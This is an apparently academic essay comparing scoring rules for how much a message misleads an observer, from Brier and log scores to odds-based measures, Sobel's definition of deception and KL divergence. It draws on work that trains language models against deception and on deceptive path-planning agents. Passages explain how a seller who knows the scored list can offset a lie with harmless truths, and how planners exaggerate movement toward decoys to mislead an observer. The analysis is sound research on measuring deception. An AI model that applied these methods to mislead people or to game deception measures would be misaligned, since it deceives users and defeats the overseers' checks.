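The paper rescales its average scores to run from 0 to 1, so a positive average does not by itself mean that a model misled anyone. Raw scores in the house-selling task generally run from −1 to 0.5, and if the rescaling is linear, a conversation that leaves the observer's beliefs unchanged scores about 0.67. Training a Llama model with a penalty for belief misalignment lowered its average on this task to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version.

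Because it uses the plain gaps, such a penalty has the side effect of rewarding overconfidence, as subtraction does. A seller gets the lowest average score by making the buyer certain of whatever is more likely than not.

### An improving score with the truth ruled out

The expected number of errors can fall while the truth disappears. Suppose a house has both a garage and a basement. The buyer gives probability 0.4 to its having both and 0.6 to its having neither, so each fact has a gap of 0.6 and she expects 1.2 errors. The seller then convinces her that it has a garage but no basement. She is now right about the garage and wrong about the basement, which makes exactly one error. Belief misalignment records an improvement of 0.2, although she has ruled out the true state and her loss on the log score is infinite. (Bayes' rule can't lift a probability from exactly zero, so strictly she must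 start with a sliver of probability on "garage only". This makes no visible difference to the sums.)

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, gives an example of the opposite case. Three propositions, A, B and C, are all true. An observer puts 0.8 on B and C being true and A false, 0.19 on A alone being true, and only about 0.003 on all three being true. She then learns that A is true. Her probability for the true state rises fivefold, a gain of 1.6 nats. But she believed B and C mainly because she disbelieved A, so her probability for each of them falls from 0.806 to 0.03. Her expected number of errors rises from about 1.2 to about 1.9. Dunn concludes that the true information misled her, although her beliefs improved greatly by the log score.

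The arithmetic in both examples is correct. The log score gives credit only for the complete description that is right in every detail, while a count of errors gives credit for each detail separately. A buyer who wants to know whether there is somewhere to park has learned something from the seller, but a buyer who needs the complete description has been misled.

### Which facts are on the list

A measure that adds up errors over a list of propositions depends on which ones someone chose to include, even when the signal and the observer's beliefs stay the same. In the misdirection case, an amphibious female sends the "terrestrial" signal. If the list contains only the true proposition that she lives at least partly on land, the signal has helped the male, because his probability for it rises from 2/3 to 1. If the list contains only the proposition that she lives at least partly in water,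 which is also true, the signal has badly misled him, because his probability for it falls from 2/3 to 2/9. If the list contains both, the signal has misled him slightly, because his expected number of errors rises from 2/3 to 7/9.

If the list consists of the states themselves ("she is terrestrial", "she is amphibious", "she is purely aquatic"), the sum is always twice the total probability on the false states. This is because the probability missing from the true state equals the probability placed on the false ones, and the sum includes both. Belief misalignment differs from plain subtraction only when the items overlap, as facts about a house do.

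The house-selling list in Abdulhai and colleagues covers size, garage, quiet, basement and backyard, but not bedrooms. A true remark about bathrooms that leads a buyer to choose a house with too few bedrooms would score zero unless it also changed her belief about one of the five listed facts. A seller who knows the list can also offset a damaging lie's effect on the score by telling harmless truths about the other items.

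### The Brier score

The Brier score keeps the idea of adding up gaps but squares each gap first. Over a list of states it is

$$\big(1 - P(s^*)\big)^2 + \sum_{s \neq s^*} P(s)^2$$

Squaring the errors in the Brier score removes the reward for unfounded certainty, which makes the score proper. The score also depends on how probability is spread across the false states, because the square of one large probability exceeds the sum of the squares of smaller probabilities with the same total. When the second state is true, the shift from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0) scores zero on the log measure but raises the Brier score from 0.667 to 0.889.

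| Case | Does a false state gain? | Change in total on false states | Brier before | Brier after | Change in Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Yes | −0.167 | 0.667 | 0.500 | −0.167 |
| Misdirection | Yes | 0.111 | 0.667 | 1.210 | 0.543 |
| Extra help | No | −0.444 | 0.667 | 0.099 | −0.568 |
| Confusion | Yes | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

Elimination meets Skyrms's condition, as do the two harmful cases. The Brier score has the correct sign in all four cases, and it ranks misdirection above confusion, the reverse of the log score's order. This fits the intuition that an observer who ends up confident of a falsehood is more deceived than one who ends up confused. But the difference is small and depends on the numbers in the test cases. The confused observer started with a probability of 2/3 on the truth. If she had started above about 0.71, with the rest evenly spread,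 confusion would have ranked higher.

### Does ruling out a falsehood always help?

The Brier score has a milder form of the shell-game problem. In *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, Lewis and Fallis imagine a murder with three suspects. Tom did it, but the detective's probabilities for Tom, Dick and Harry are (1/7, 3/7, 3/7). She then gets evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so her probabilities become (1/4, 3/4, 0). Her Brier score gets worse, rising from 54/49 (1.10) to 18/16 (1.13), so a witness who only gave Harry a truthful alibi would count as having misled her.

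With more suspects, the Brier score can keep rising for longer. Suppose Tom, who is guilty, starts a third as probable as each of the others, and alibis clear the others one by one. When $n$ innocent suspects remain, the score is $9n(n+1)/(3n+1)^2$. It is 1.03 with ten innocent suspects and rises with each alibi to 1.125 with one, then drops to zero when the last alibi comes in. Every alibi makes the detective more confident that Tom is guilty, but by this score every alibi except the last moves her further from the truth.

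None of this happens if the detective starts with equal probabilities. If there are three suspects and she suspects the two innocent ones equally, it happens only when she thinks each of them is more than 2.73 times as likely to be guilty as Tom. Lewis and Fallis reply that a single piece of misleading evidence early on could put anyone in that position. Observers who already favor a false answer are also the ones an honest speaker most needs to correct.

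Defenders of the Brier score can point out that updating on the alibi still improves the detective's expected score, which is all she can aim for without knowing who did it. Lewis and Fallis answer that whether her beliefs have in fact moved closer to the truth is a separate question, to be answered from a God's-eye view. Their question is the relevant one for measuring misleadingness, because the measure takes the true state as given.

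Dunn accepts that the detective is worse off, because her suspicion is now concentrated on one innocent man. He also argues that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others, but Dick and Harry are equally wrong. Lewis and Fallis grant for the sake of argument that concentrating suspicion can do harm. A shift from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) would certainly leave her worse off, since the probability that Tom is guilty doesn't rise. After the alibi, however, Tom's probability has risen in the same proportion as Dick's.

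### Ratios or differences

That last step assumes that ratios are the right way to compare gains, and Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, denies it. The alibi multiplies the probabilities of Tom and Dick by the same 1.75, so by ratios it favours neither. By differences, Dick gains 0.32 and Tom only 0.11, so the alibi favours Dick, and it is no surprise that the score gets worse. Park proves that the Brier score never gets worse if the truth gains at least as many percentage points as every falsehood does. Write $\delta_s$ for the change in the probability of state $s$. The Brier score then improves by

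$$\Big(\delta_{s^*} - \sum_s \delta_s P(s)\Big) + \Big(\delta_{s^*} - \sum_s \delta_s P(s \mid m)\Big)$$

Each sum is a weighted average of the changes, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the truth has the largest gain, neither bracket can be negative.

Park also argues that ratios give the wrong result when the truth is very specific. Someone draws a card from a shuffled pack, and the organisers will cancel a lottery unless it is a heart. The observer's ticket has one chance in a hundred of winning if the lottery goes ahead. Her probabilities are 1/400 for a heart and a win, 99/400 for a heart and a loss, 1/4 for a diamond and 1/2 for a black card. The truth is a heart and a win. She learns that the card isn't black, and each remaining probability doubles. Her Brier score worsens from 1.369 to 1.485, whereas with one chance in two of winning it would have improved from 1.094 to 0.875.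 Park thinks a good measure should depend in this way on how specific the true state is. That may be right for theories of evidence, but it is hard to accept as a verdict on the person who told her that the card isn't black, since the remark is true and doesn't change the odds she gives a diamond against a winning heart.

Park shows that every strictly proper score improves when an observer rules out a falsehood, if the observer initially considered the remaining states equally probable. The dispute is only about observers who already favoured some of those states over others.

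### Cases from the history of science

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) argue in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* that such observers are common. In 1887 the Michelson-Morley experiment refuted the theory that the Earth moves through a stationary ether. This left the false theory that the Earth drags the ether with it, and the true possibility, which few physicists then took seriously, that there is no ether. If a physicist gave 4% to "no ether" and 48% to each ether theory before the experiment, her Brier score would have worsened from 1.38 to about 1.7 after it. The paper finds the same pattern in Semmelweis's hand-washing experiments. They ruled out "bad air" as the cause of childbed fever, but most of the probability went to his own mistaken theory of "cadaveric particles" instead of to microbes, and the score worsened from 1.66 to 1.81.

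In both cases the truth starts out very improbable. To show that this isn't necessary, Lewis and colleagues add a scientist in 1999 who gives 0.45 to autism having environmental causes other than the MMR vaccine (the truth), 0.5 to its having no environmental causes and 0.05 to the vaccine being a cause. Studies then rule out the vaccine, and they report that the scientist's Brier score rises from 0.555 to 0.562. But the score rises only because the new probabilities are rounded to 0.47 and 0.53. Without rounding, it falls very slightly, to 0.554. The general point still holds with slightly different numbers. If the scientist starts from 0.43, 0.52 and 0.05, the score does get worse, rising from 0.598 to 0.599.

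The historical cases make Park's position harder to accept, because anyone who uses the Brier score as a measure of accuracy has to say that a sensible physicist who learned of Michelson and Morley's result ended up further from the truth. But the cases can't be mathematical counterexamples, since Park's theorem shows that whenever the Brier score gets worse, some falsehood has gained more percentage points than the truth.

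### Scores that avoid the problem

The log score never gets worse when an observer rules out a falsehood, because the truth's probability can only rise. But philosophers also want to use accuracy to prove that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and for that they need scores that apply to any collection of propositions. These scores usually add up a penalty for each proposition, and Lewis and Fallis show that such a sum can get worse when an observer rules out a falsehood. Let $g(x)$ be the penalty for a gap of $x$ between belief and truth value, the same for true and false propositions. If the score is strictly proper, an observer at 1/2 must expect to do worse by jumping to certainty, so $2g(1/2) < g(0) + g(1)$. Two half-believed falsehoods therefore carry a smaller total penalty than one that is fully believed and one that is ruled out. If the first state is true,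 a shift from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) thus raises the total. If the penalty is continuous, the total still rises when the truth starts with a small enough positive probability and the observer rules out the third state, scaling up the other two probabilities in proportion.

The result applies to belief misalignment if its gaps are squared. Squaring would stop the measure from rewarding overconfidence, but it would sometimes penalise a speaker for truthfully ruling something out. The unsquared version avoids this penalty on a list of mutually exclusive states only because it isn't proper.

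Someone who models the observer by Bayes' rule has already assumed that her beliefs obey the laws of probability, so the missing proof costs nothing here. That leaves the log score available, and also the spherical score, which takes account of how false probability is spread:

$$1 - \frac{P(s^*)}{\sqrt{\sum_s P(s)^2}}$$

Lower is better, and the score is strictly proper. Ruling out a false state removes a term from under the square root and multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor, which cancels, so the score improves whenever the truth had any probability at all. The score worsens by 0.130 when the probabilities shift from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0), while the log score stays the same. On the test cases it gives 0.303 for misdirection and 0.365 for confusion, the same order as the log score, so taking the spread of false probability into account is not enough to rank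 misdirection as worse than confusion. The Brier score ranks it as worse because it gives the spread so much weight, which also makes it penalise the witness who clears Harry.

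## Shifts in the odds between the truth and its rivals

When the alibi clears Harry, the detective's probabilities for Tom and Dick grow in the same proportion, so she still thinks Dick three times as likely as Tom to be guilty. A measure based on the ratio of the truth's probability to a rival's therefore doesn't penalise the witness. The odds of the true state $s^*$ against a rival $r$ are $P(s^*)/P(r)$. The logarithm of this ratio, called the log-odds, is zero when the observer thinks the two equally likely and negative when she favours the rival. The odds of the truth against all its rivals together are $P(s^*)/(1-P(s^*))$.

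### Weight of evidence

Writing out Bayes' rule for the true state and for one rival, and dividing the first by the second, gives

$$\ln \frac{P(s^* \mid m)}{P(r \mid m)} = \ln \frac{P(s^*)}{P(r)} + \ln \frac{\pi(m \mid s^*)}{\pi(m \mid r)}$$

The last term, the log likelihood ratio, compares how often the observer expects this message in the true state with how often she expects it in the rival state. It doesn't contain her prior. The trusting house buyer expects to hear "quiet" for one in ten noisy streets and nine in ten quiet ones. If the street is noisy, hearing "quiet" therefore divides her odds on the truth by nine, a fall of 2.197 nats in her log odds, whatever she believed beforehand.

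I. J. Good (1985), in *Weight of Evidence*, calls this term the weight of evidence and writes the equation as initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. He requires that the weight depend only on the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false, and that the final probability depend only on the weight and the initial probability. These requirements make the weight a function of the likelihood ratio, and taking the logarithm allows weights to be added. Alan Turing used the idea in wartime codebreaking and named the unit for base-10 logarithms the ban. A tenth of a ban, or deciban, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 4, which Good thought was about the smallest weight people can perceive.

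Good's example of a loaded die shows how decibans add. Suppose a die is fair, but the observer suspects that it is loaded to land on six one time in three. A six is twice as likely with a loaded die as with a fair one, so it counts 3 decibans against the truth. Any other number is four fifths as likely, so it counts about 1 deciban in the truth's favour. Three sixes and nine other numbers nearly cancel out, in any order.

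Weights add up this simply only if the messages are independent within each state. Otherwise the observer has to weigh each message given the earlier ones. Good (2003) points out in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* that evidence she has already used then has a weight of zero. If a seller says "quiet" twice, the repetition tells the buyer nothing new. If she started at even odds and treats it as fresh evidence, she ends at 81 to 1 against the truth instead of 9 to 1.

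Even good evidence sometimes favours a falsehood. Turing showed that if weights of evidence follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of their average. Good calls this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". Suppose reports of a certain kind favour the truth by 16 decibans on average (a factor of 40). About 9% of them will favour the falsehood, and one in 740 will favour it by a factor of more than 100. So an agent who honestly passes on noisy evidence will occasionally cause a large shift against the truth.

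### Several rivals at once

The shift against all rivals together does depend on the prior. To calculate it, the observer needs to know how likely the message is if the truth is false, and that depends on which falsehood she has in mind. The likelihood is an average over the rivals, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is compared with the others:

$$\text{shift} = \ln \frac{\pi(m \mid s^*)}{\sum_{r \neq s^*} w_r\, \pi(m \mid r)}, \qquad w_r = \frac{P(r)}{1 - P(s^*)}$$

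In the misdirection case, where the male starts with equal probabilities, the truth's odds against both rivals together fall from 1/2 to 2/7. But suppose he starts from (1/9, 1/3, 5/9), so that he gives the truth the same probability but strongly suspects that the female is aquatic. The same signal takes him to (7/13, 6/13, 0), and the truth's odds rise from 1/2 to 6/7. In both cases, the truth's odds against "terrestrial" alone fall by a factor of 7/2.

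Good regards weight of evidence mainly as a tool for comparing two hypotheses at a time, and suggests treating a larger set like an all-play-all chess tournament. In the results below for the four test cases, positive numbers mean that the odds moved against the truth.

| Case | Fall against S1 | Fall against S3 | Fall against both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 0 | −∞ | −0.693 |
| Misdirection | 1.253 | −∞ | 0.560 |
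| Extra help | −1.253 | −∞ | −1.946 |
| Confusion | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

The last column always has the same sign as the fall in the log score, because the odds rise and fall with the probability of the truth. The pairwise columns give more detail. In the misdirection case, they show that the odds of the truth fell sharply against "terrestrial", while "aquatic" was ruled out. But there is no useful way to add these columns up, because ruling out a single falsehood counts as an infinite gain, which outweighs any finite loss against another rival.

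### The same evidence from three starting points

With a single rival, the log-odds shift and the fall in the log score always give the same result on whether a message misled the observer, but they can differ widely on how much. In the table, three observers receive the same nine-to-one evidence against the truth.

| Truth before | Truth after | Fall in log-odds | Fall in log score | Fall by subtraction |
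|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.917 | 2.197 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.197 | 1.609 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 2.197 | 2.104 | 0.088 |

The log-odds change both because the probability of the truth falls and because the probability of the falsehood rises. For the first observer, the probability of the truth falls by a factor of 1.08, while that of the falsehood rises by a factor of 8.33, from 1% to 8.3%. For the third, the truth's probability falls by a factor of 8.2 and the falsehood's rises by a factor of 1.10. Each pair of factors multiplies to nine, but the log score includes only the first factor of each pair.

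Good would choose the log-odds. He objects to measuring support for a hypothesis by subtraction, because a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 doesn't mean the same thing as a rise from 3/4 to 1, and a rise of 1/4 from 0.9 is impossible. He extends the objection to the ratio of the probabilities before and after, and to the logarithm of that ratio, which is the change in the log score. The same problem arises when the probability falls. Halving the truth's probability always lowers the log score by 0.693 nats, but the evidence against the truth needed to halve it is about 2 to 1 if the probability starts at 0.02, 3 to 1 if it starts at 0.5, and 101 to 1 if it starts at 0.99.

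Good was studying the strength of evidence, however, and strong evidence may do little harm to someone who is already sure of the truth. An observer who falls from 0.999999 to 0.99 loses 9.2 nats of log-odds, more than four times as much as someone who falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Yet she is still 99% sure of the truth, and it would be odd to call her the more misled of the two. Her loss under the log score is only 0.01, so that score better measures how much a message misled a particular observer, although its ranking of the other two observers is debatable. It gives the larger loss to the one who already thought the truth unlikely, while subtraction gives it to the one who was undecided and ended up nine to one in favour of a falsehood.

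The log-odds shift is better suited to judging the message or the agent. Calculating it requires a model of how the observer interprets messages but not of what she believed beforehand, which the agent may have had no way of knowing. It also assigns equal blame to agents who make the same statement. Suppose three sellers, one after another, tell a buyer that a noisy street is quiet, and she treats each statement as independent evidence. Her probability for the truth falls from 0.99 to 0.917, then to 0.55 and then to 0.12. The three statements lower her log score by 0.08, 0.51 and 1.53 nats respectively, but each lowers her log-odds for the truth by 2.197.

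### Comparing a message with the alternatives

Sobel uses the truth's odds against each rival to define deception. On his definition, a message $m$ is deceptive if the agent could have sent another message $n$ that would have left the truth better placed. More precisely, the belief that $m$ induces must be a mixture of the belief that $n$ would have induced and some wholly false belief:

$$P(\cdot \mid m) = p\,P(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho$$

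Here $\rho$ is any belief that gives the true state zero probability, $p$ is less than 1, and $n$ must leave the true state some probability. Sobel makes the comparison with other messages rather than with the prior because he thinks an agent should always have some way to avoid deceiving. The condition concerns only beliefs, not the agent's motive or gain, so it is closer to what other writers call misleading.

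Sobel proves that the definition is equivalent to a condition on ratios. For each state that $n$ leaves possible, divide its probability after $m$ by its probability after $n$. The message $m$ is deceptive if the truth has the smallest ratio and the two beliefs differ. Choosing a deceptive $m$ over $n$ therefore lowers the odds of the truth against at least one of these rival states and raises them against none. The truth's ratio is $p$, so the choice changes the log score by $-\ln p$.

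By this test, the signal in the misdirection case isn't deceptive if the only alternative is silence and the male doesn't update on silence. His belief would have stayed at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and after the signal it is (7/9, 2/9, 0). Dividing the second belief by the first gives ratios of 7/3 for S1, 2/3 for the truth and 0 for S3. The truth's ratio isn't the smallest, because the signal ruled out S3.

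The result changes if one compares the "terrestrial" signal with the "amphibious" signal from the extra-help case, which the same female could have sent under the same policy. The "amphibious" signal would have led to (2/9, 7/9, 0). Both signals rule out S3. Dividing the male's probabilities after "terrestrial" by those after "amphibious" gives 7/2 for S1 and 2/7 for the truth, so the "terrestrial" signal is deceptive. His belief after it is a weighted average of the belief he would have had after "amphibious", with weight 2/7, and certainty that she is terrestrial, with weight 5/7.

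Comparing the message with a signal that only ruled out S3, as in the elimination case, also exposes the misdirection. Relative to the beliefs that signal would produce, (1/2, 1/2, 0), the probability ratios are 14/9 for S1 and 4/9 for the truth. An agent can't use the helpful part of a message to excuse the harmful part if it could have sent the helpful part alone.

Under the definition, if the amphibious female has a signal that would make the male certain of her type, any signal that leaves him less than certain is deceptive. This includes the signal in the extra-help case, which raises his probability for the truth from 1/3 to 7/9. Sobel accepts this consequence and says that partly revealing the truth is deceptive when full disclosure is possible. That consequence is hard to reconcile with treating extra help as a control case in which nobody is misled.

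### Strong deception

Sobel also calls a message strongly deceptive if some alternative message would have led to a belief on the straight line between the observer's actual belief and complete certainty in the truth. Along this line, the probabilities of the falsehoods stay in the same proportions to one another. Compared with the alternative, the actual message therefore lowers the odds of the truth against every falsehood by the same factor.

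The confusion case fits this definition if the performer could have left the observer's belief unchanged. The observer's earlier belief, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), is an even mixture of her later belief, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and certainty that the ball is under the middle cup. This is why all three entries in the confusion row of the log-odds table are the same. Misdirection is also strongly deceptive compared with extra help, because only two states remain possible.

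If the second of three states is true, a message that leads to beliefs of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) when silence would have left (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is deceptive but not strongly so. The odds of the true state against the first fall from 1:1 to 1:2, while its odds against the third stay at 1:1. The definitions coincide when there are two states, but with more, as Sobel notes, three beliefs seldom fall on one line.

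### Beliefs that the definition cannot rank

The lecture slides *Deception and Damage* (2023) describe deception as a partial order on beliefs, meaning that some pairs of beliefs cannot be ranked. Every pair can be ranked when there are only two states. With three or more, a message can raise the odds of the truth against one rival and lower them against another, in which case Sobel's definition ranks neither belief above the other.

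Compared with equal probabilities on three states, a belief is worse if it gives the truth the lowest probability and better if it gives the truth the highest, including ties. If the truth comes second, as in the misdirection case, the definition does not rank the two beliefs. With ten states, it gives no ranking when the truth is in any of the eight places between first and last.

Fallis and Lewis rank the misdirection belief below the prior, but their argument requires assumptions about how to value different ways of spreading probability over falsehoods. Sobel's definition needs no such assumptions, but it can still conflict with scores that make them, as Harry's alibi shows. The detective's earlier belief, (1/7, 3/7, 3/7), is four sevenths of her later belief, (1/4, 3/4, 0), mixed with three sevenths of certainty that Harry did it. By Sobel's definition, a witness who could have given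 the alibi but kept silent would therefore have deceived her. Yet by the Brier score, the witness who gave the alibi made her belief less accurate.

### Rank and gap in path planning

Research on deceptive path planning uses a simpler test, which is whether the observer currently considers the truth the most probable option. The observer tries to infer which of several possible goals an agent is traveling toward. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations while an assassin's controller watches the route. A step on the path is truthful if the observer then thinks the real goal more probable than every other goal. Otherwise the step is deceptive, even if the real goal is tied for first place.

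In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021), the observer's log-odds between two goals shift by roughly the agent's progress toward one minus its progress toward the other. The shift depends only on the agent's starting and current positions, so walking toward a decoy and back leaves the odds unchanged. An observer who expects agents to wander inefficiently infers nothing from their movements, so the agent can't mislead her.

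Masters and Sardina also measure how far the false goal is ahead. Their name for this kind of deception is simulation, or "showing the false", and its size is

$$\max_{r \neq s^*} P(r \mid m) - P(s^* \mid m)$$

where $m$ now stands for the movements the observer has seen. Savas and colleagues use the same gap as an objective. At each step their agent pays a cost equal to one plus the real goal's probability minus that of the leading decoy, so it saves by exaggerating its movement toward the decoy.

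For the four test cases, these criteria and Sobel's test give very different results:

| Case | Deceptive by Sobel's test, compared with an unchanged belief? | Does the truth lead every rival? | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | No | No, it ties with S1 | 0 |
| Misdirection | No | No | 0.556 |
| Extra help | No | Yes | −0.556 |
| Confusion | Yes | No, all three tie | 0 |

Rank and gap describe the observer's current belief, not how the agent changed it. If all goals start equally probable, every path with more than one possible goal begins with a deceptive step, before the agent has moved. Elimination counts as deceptive although the observer has learned something, while a step that lowers the probability of the true goal from 0.9 to 0.51 counts as truthful. To measure how much the agent has misled the observer, one has to subtract the gap at the start. Misdirection then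 scores 0.556 and confusion 0.5, the same order as with the Brier score.

An experiment by Masters and Sardina shows how often the rank test classifies innocent behaviour as deceptive. They planned routes on game maps with one real goal and three decoys. Every step close enough to the real goal is truthful, so they tested each route at points before it reached that zone. A tenth of the way to the zone, 78% of ordinary shortest paths were at a deceptive step, and halfway there, 40% still were. These paths were planned without any attempt to deceive, but they fitted more than one destination.

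The size of the truthful zone depends on the layout. If the real goal is a distance $a$ from the start, a decoy is a distance $b$ from the start and the two goals are $c$ apart, no step within $(c + a - b)/2$ of the real goal can be deceptive with respect to that decoy. For example, if both goals are 10 kilometres from the start and 4 kilometres apart, an agent can take deceptive steps until it is 2 kilometres from the real goal. One of the planning strategies kept every tested point before the zone deceptive, with routes only 15% longer than the shortest ones. Visiting the decoy first was just as deceptive but made the routes 74% longer.

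### Hiding the truth and choosing the falsehood

Deceptive planners can also hide the real goal without promoting a false one. Masters and Sardina measure this by entropy, which is highest when the observer thinks all the goals are equally likely. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the agent chooses actions that keep entropy high while making progress toward its real goal. It drops a decoy from the calculation once heading toward it would look irrational. Entropy doesn't depend on which state is true, so misdirection and extra help both leave the observer with 0.764 bits of entropy. It measures how well the agent has hidden its goal, but an observer can be uncertain without anyone having misled her.

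Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, distinguish three aims that an agent might have:

- Diversionary deception leads the observer to any wrong conclusion about the agent's goal.
- Targeted deception leads her to a particular wrong conclusion chosen in advance.
- Equivocal deception leads her to think the real goal and a chosen false one equally likely.

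A diversionary agent needs the truth to fall behind any rival, a targeted agent needs a chosen rival to take the lead, and an equivocal agent needs the log-odds between the truth and a chosen rival to be zero. Misdirection is diversionary, and also targeted if the female was aiming for "terrestrial". Elimination meets the condition for equivocal deception because the male ends up thinking "terrestrial" and "amphibious" equally likely, although he also thought so before the signal.

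Kim and colleagues tested the three strategies in simulations of network defence, in which an adversary watches several agents and tries to work out which are real and which are decoys. A parameter sets how much weight the agents give to deception compared with performance. For diversionary deception, a higher weight makes the agents behave less like they would if they had nothing to hide. In one set of tests, with one real agent and four decoys, the adversary identified the real agent in all 100 runs when the weight was 0.3 or less, in none when it was 0.4 or 0.5, and in 42 when it was 0.9. Because the adversary can be right more often when agents try harder to deceive it, measuring their effort can't replace measuring what the observer believes.

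## Divergence from the belief a truthful policy would have produced

The fourth family of measures compares the observer's belief after a message with the truthful-policy posterior, the belief she would have held if the agent had followed an honest rule for choosing what to say. For example, a buyer who complains that a seller misled her often means that she would have believed something else had he been honest. Anyone using these measures must first specify the honest rule, and people disagree about what it should be.

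### KL divergence and its two directions

Let $T(s)$ be the probability that the truthful-policy posterior gives to state $s$, and $Q(s \mid m)$ the probability that the observer actually gives it after message $m$. The usual way to compare the two is KL divergence, which gives different results depending on which belief comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, Q) = \sum_s T(s) \ln \frac{T(s)}{Q(s \mid m)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, T) = \sum_s Q(s \mid m) \ln \frac{Q(s \mid m)}{T(s)}$$

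The first version is the loss in log score that someone who held the honest belief would expect from replacing it with the observer's actual belief. It is infinite if the observer has ruled out a state that the truthful policy would have left open. The second version is infinite if she still considers possible a state that the truthful policy would have ruled out. For example, if an honest signal would have led to (1/2, 1/2, 0) but the observer ignores it and stays at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the first version gives 0.405 nats and the second is infinite. The first is usually more suitable, since merely failing to learn something isn't an unlimited harm.

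Both versions can be infinite at once. Fallis and Lewis describe a variant of their species in which females have only two signals. At first, terrestrial females use one signal, and amphibious and aquatic females share the other. But an amphibious female earns 5 instead of 2 by posing as terrestrial. Once amphibious females do this two times in seven, a male who gets the "terrestrial" signal forms the misdirection belief, (7/9, 2/9, 0). If an amphibious female had kept to the original policy, he would have believed (0, 1/2, 1/2). He now rules out "aquatic", which he would have considered possible after the honest signal, and favours "terrestrial", which he would have ruled out.

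"Aquatic" is false, so ruling it out did him no harm, but that alone makes the first version infinite. It would be infinite even if he had ended at the extra-help belief, (2/9, 7/9, 0). A common remedy is to replace zeros with a small constant, but the constant then largely determines the score. For the extra-help belief, a constant of 0.001 gives 2.9 nats and a constant of 0.000001 gives 6.3 nats.

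### Equal scores for harm and help

The measure has a more serious problem even when it is finite. Suppose that honest females would say only "terrestrial or amphibious" or "aquatic", as in the elimination case. The truthful-policy posterior for an amphibious female is then (1/2, 1/2, 0). Misdirection leads to (7/9, 2/9, 0), and its score is

$$\tfrac12 \ln \frac{1/2}{7/9} + \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1/2}{2/9} = 0.185 \text{ nats}$$

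Extra help leads to the belief (2/9, 7/9, 0), which swaps the two fractions in the sum and leaves the total at 0.185. If the divergence is taken in the other direction, both signals score 0.163. The male gives the truth a probability of 2/9 after one signal and 7/9 after the other, but the two beliefs are equally far from the one he would have held under the truthful policy. The deceptive regret that Abdulhai and colleagues tested has the same defect.

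To restore the direction, one can compare the two beliefs only at the true state:

$$\ln T(s^*) - \ln Q(s^* \mid m)$$

This is the log score under the truthful policy minus the actual log score. Misdirection now scores 0.81, and extra help scores −0.44. KL divergence is the average of this signed score over the states, weighted by the honest belief. If the female were terrestrial, the misdirection belief would score −0.44 instead of 0.81, and the average of the two is 0.185, the KL divergence. Someone who knew only what the truthful policy reveals would therefore expect a score equal to the KL divergence.

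This divergence is a reasonable measure when the truthful policy would pass on everything the agent knows. Suppose a seller is 80% sure that a street is noisy, and a frank seller would have brought the buyer to the same 80%. Instead he says "quiet", and she ends up only 10% sure that it is noisy. The divergence is 1.36 nats. Judged by his probabilities, all of it is harm, because the log score is proper, so any departure from them worsens her expected score. In the extra-help case, by contrast, the female's signal carries information about her type that "terrestrial or amphibious" leaves out, so a departure from the honest belief can be an improvement.

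If the truthful policy reveals the state, $T$ assigns probability 1 to the truth, and both the signed score and $\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, Q)$ reduce to $-\ln Q(s^* \mid m)$, the surprisal of the truth. No other detail of the reference policy then affects either measure.

### The choice of baseline

The signed formula works with any baseline. Replacing $T$ with the prior gives the fall in the log score, and replacing it with the best belief the agent could have induced gives a measure of missed opportunity. The table shows the results for each baseline in the four test cases. The "best available signal" column assumes the policies described in the first section and an observer who knows them.

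| Case | Prior | "S1 or S2" | Best available signal | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | −0.405 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Misdirection | 0.405 | 0.811 | 1.253 | 1.504 |
| Extra help | −0.847 | −0.442 | 0 | 0.251 |
| Confusion | 0.693 | 0.875 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

In the confusion case, the performer always makes his remark when the ball is under an outer cup, so his silence would have revealed that it was under the middle one. Silence, his best available signal, is therefore as informative as full disclosure.

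For a given prior and true state, switching from one fixed baseline to another adds the same amount to every message's score. This can change which messages count as misleading, but not which of two messages is worse. An agent trained to lower its score would therefore have the same incentives when choosing between messages under either baseline, provided it couldn't influence the baseline. Comparisons between observers with different priors, however, can change with the baseline. Confusion scores higher than misdirection when measured from the prior, but lower when measured from full disclosure, a baseline that doesn't account for how much the observer knew at the start.

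The observer's prior belief is the easiest baseline to obtain, because one can ask her what she believes before the agent speaks. Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) use this baseline, and count an agent as deceptive if the observer would have done better by never interacting with it. Sobel objects that this baseline can leave an agent no way to avoid deceiving, and points out that a message can count as deceptive even when the agent's choice of message has no influence on the observer's belief.

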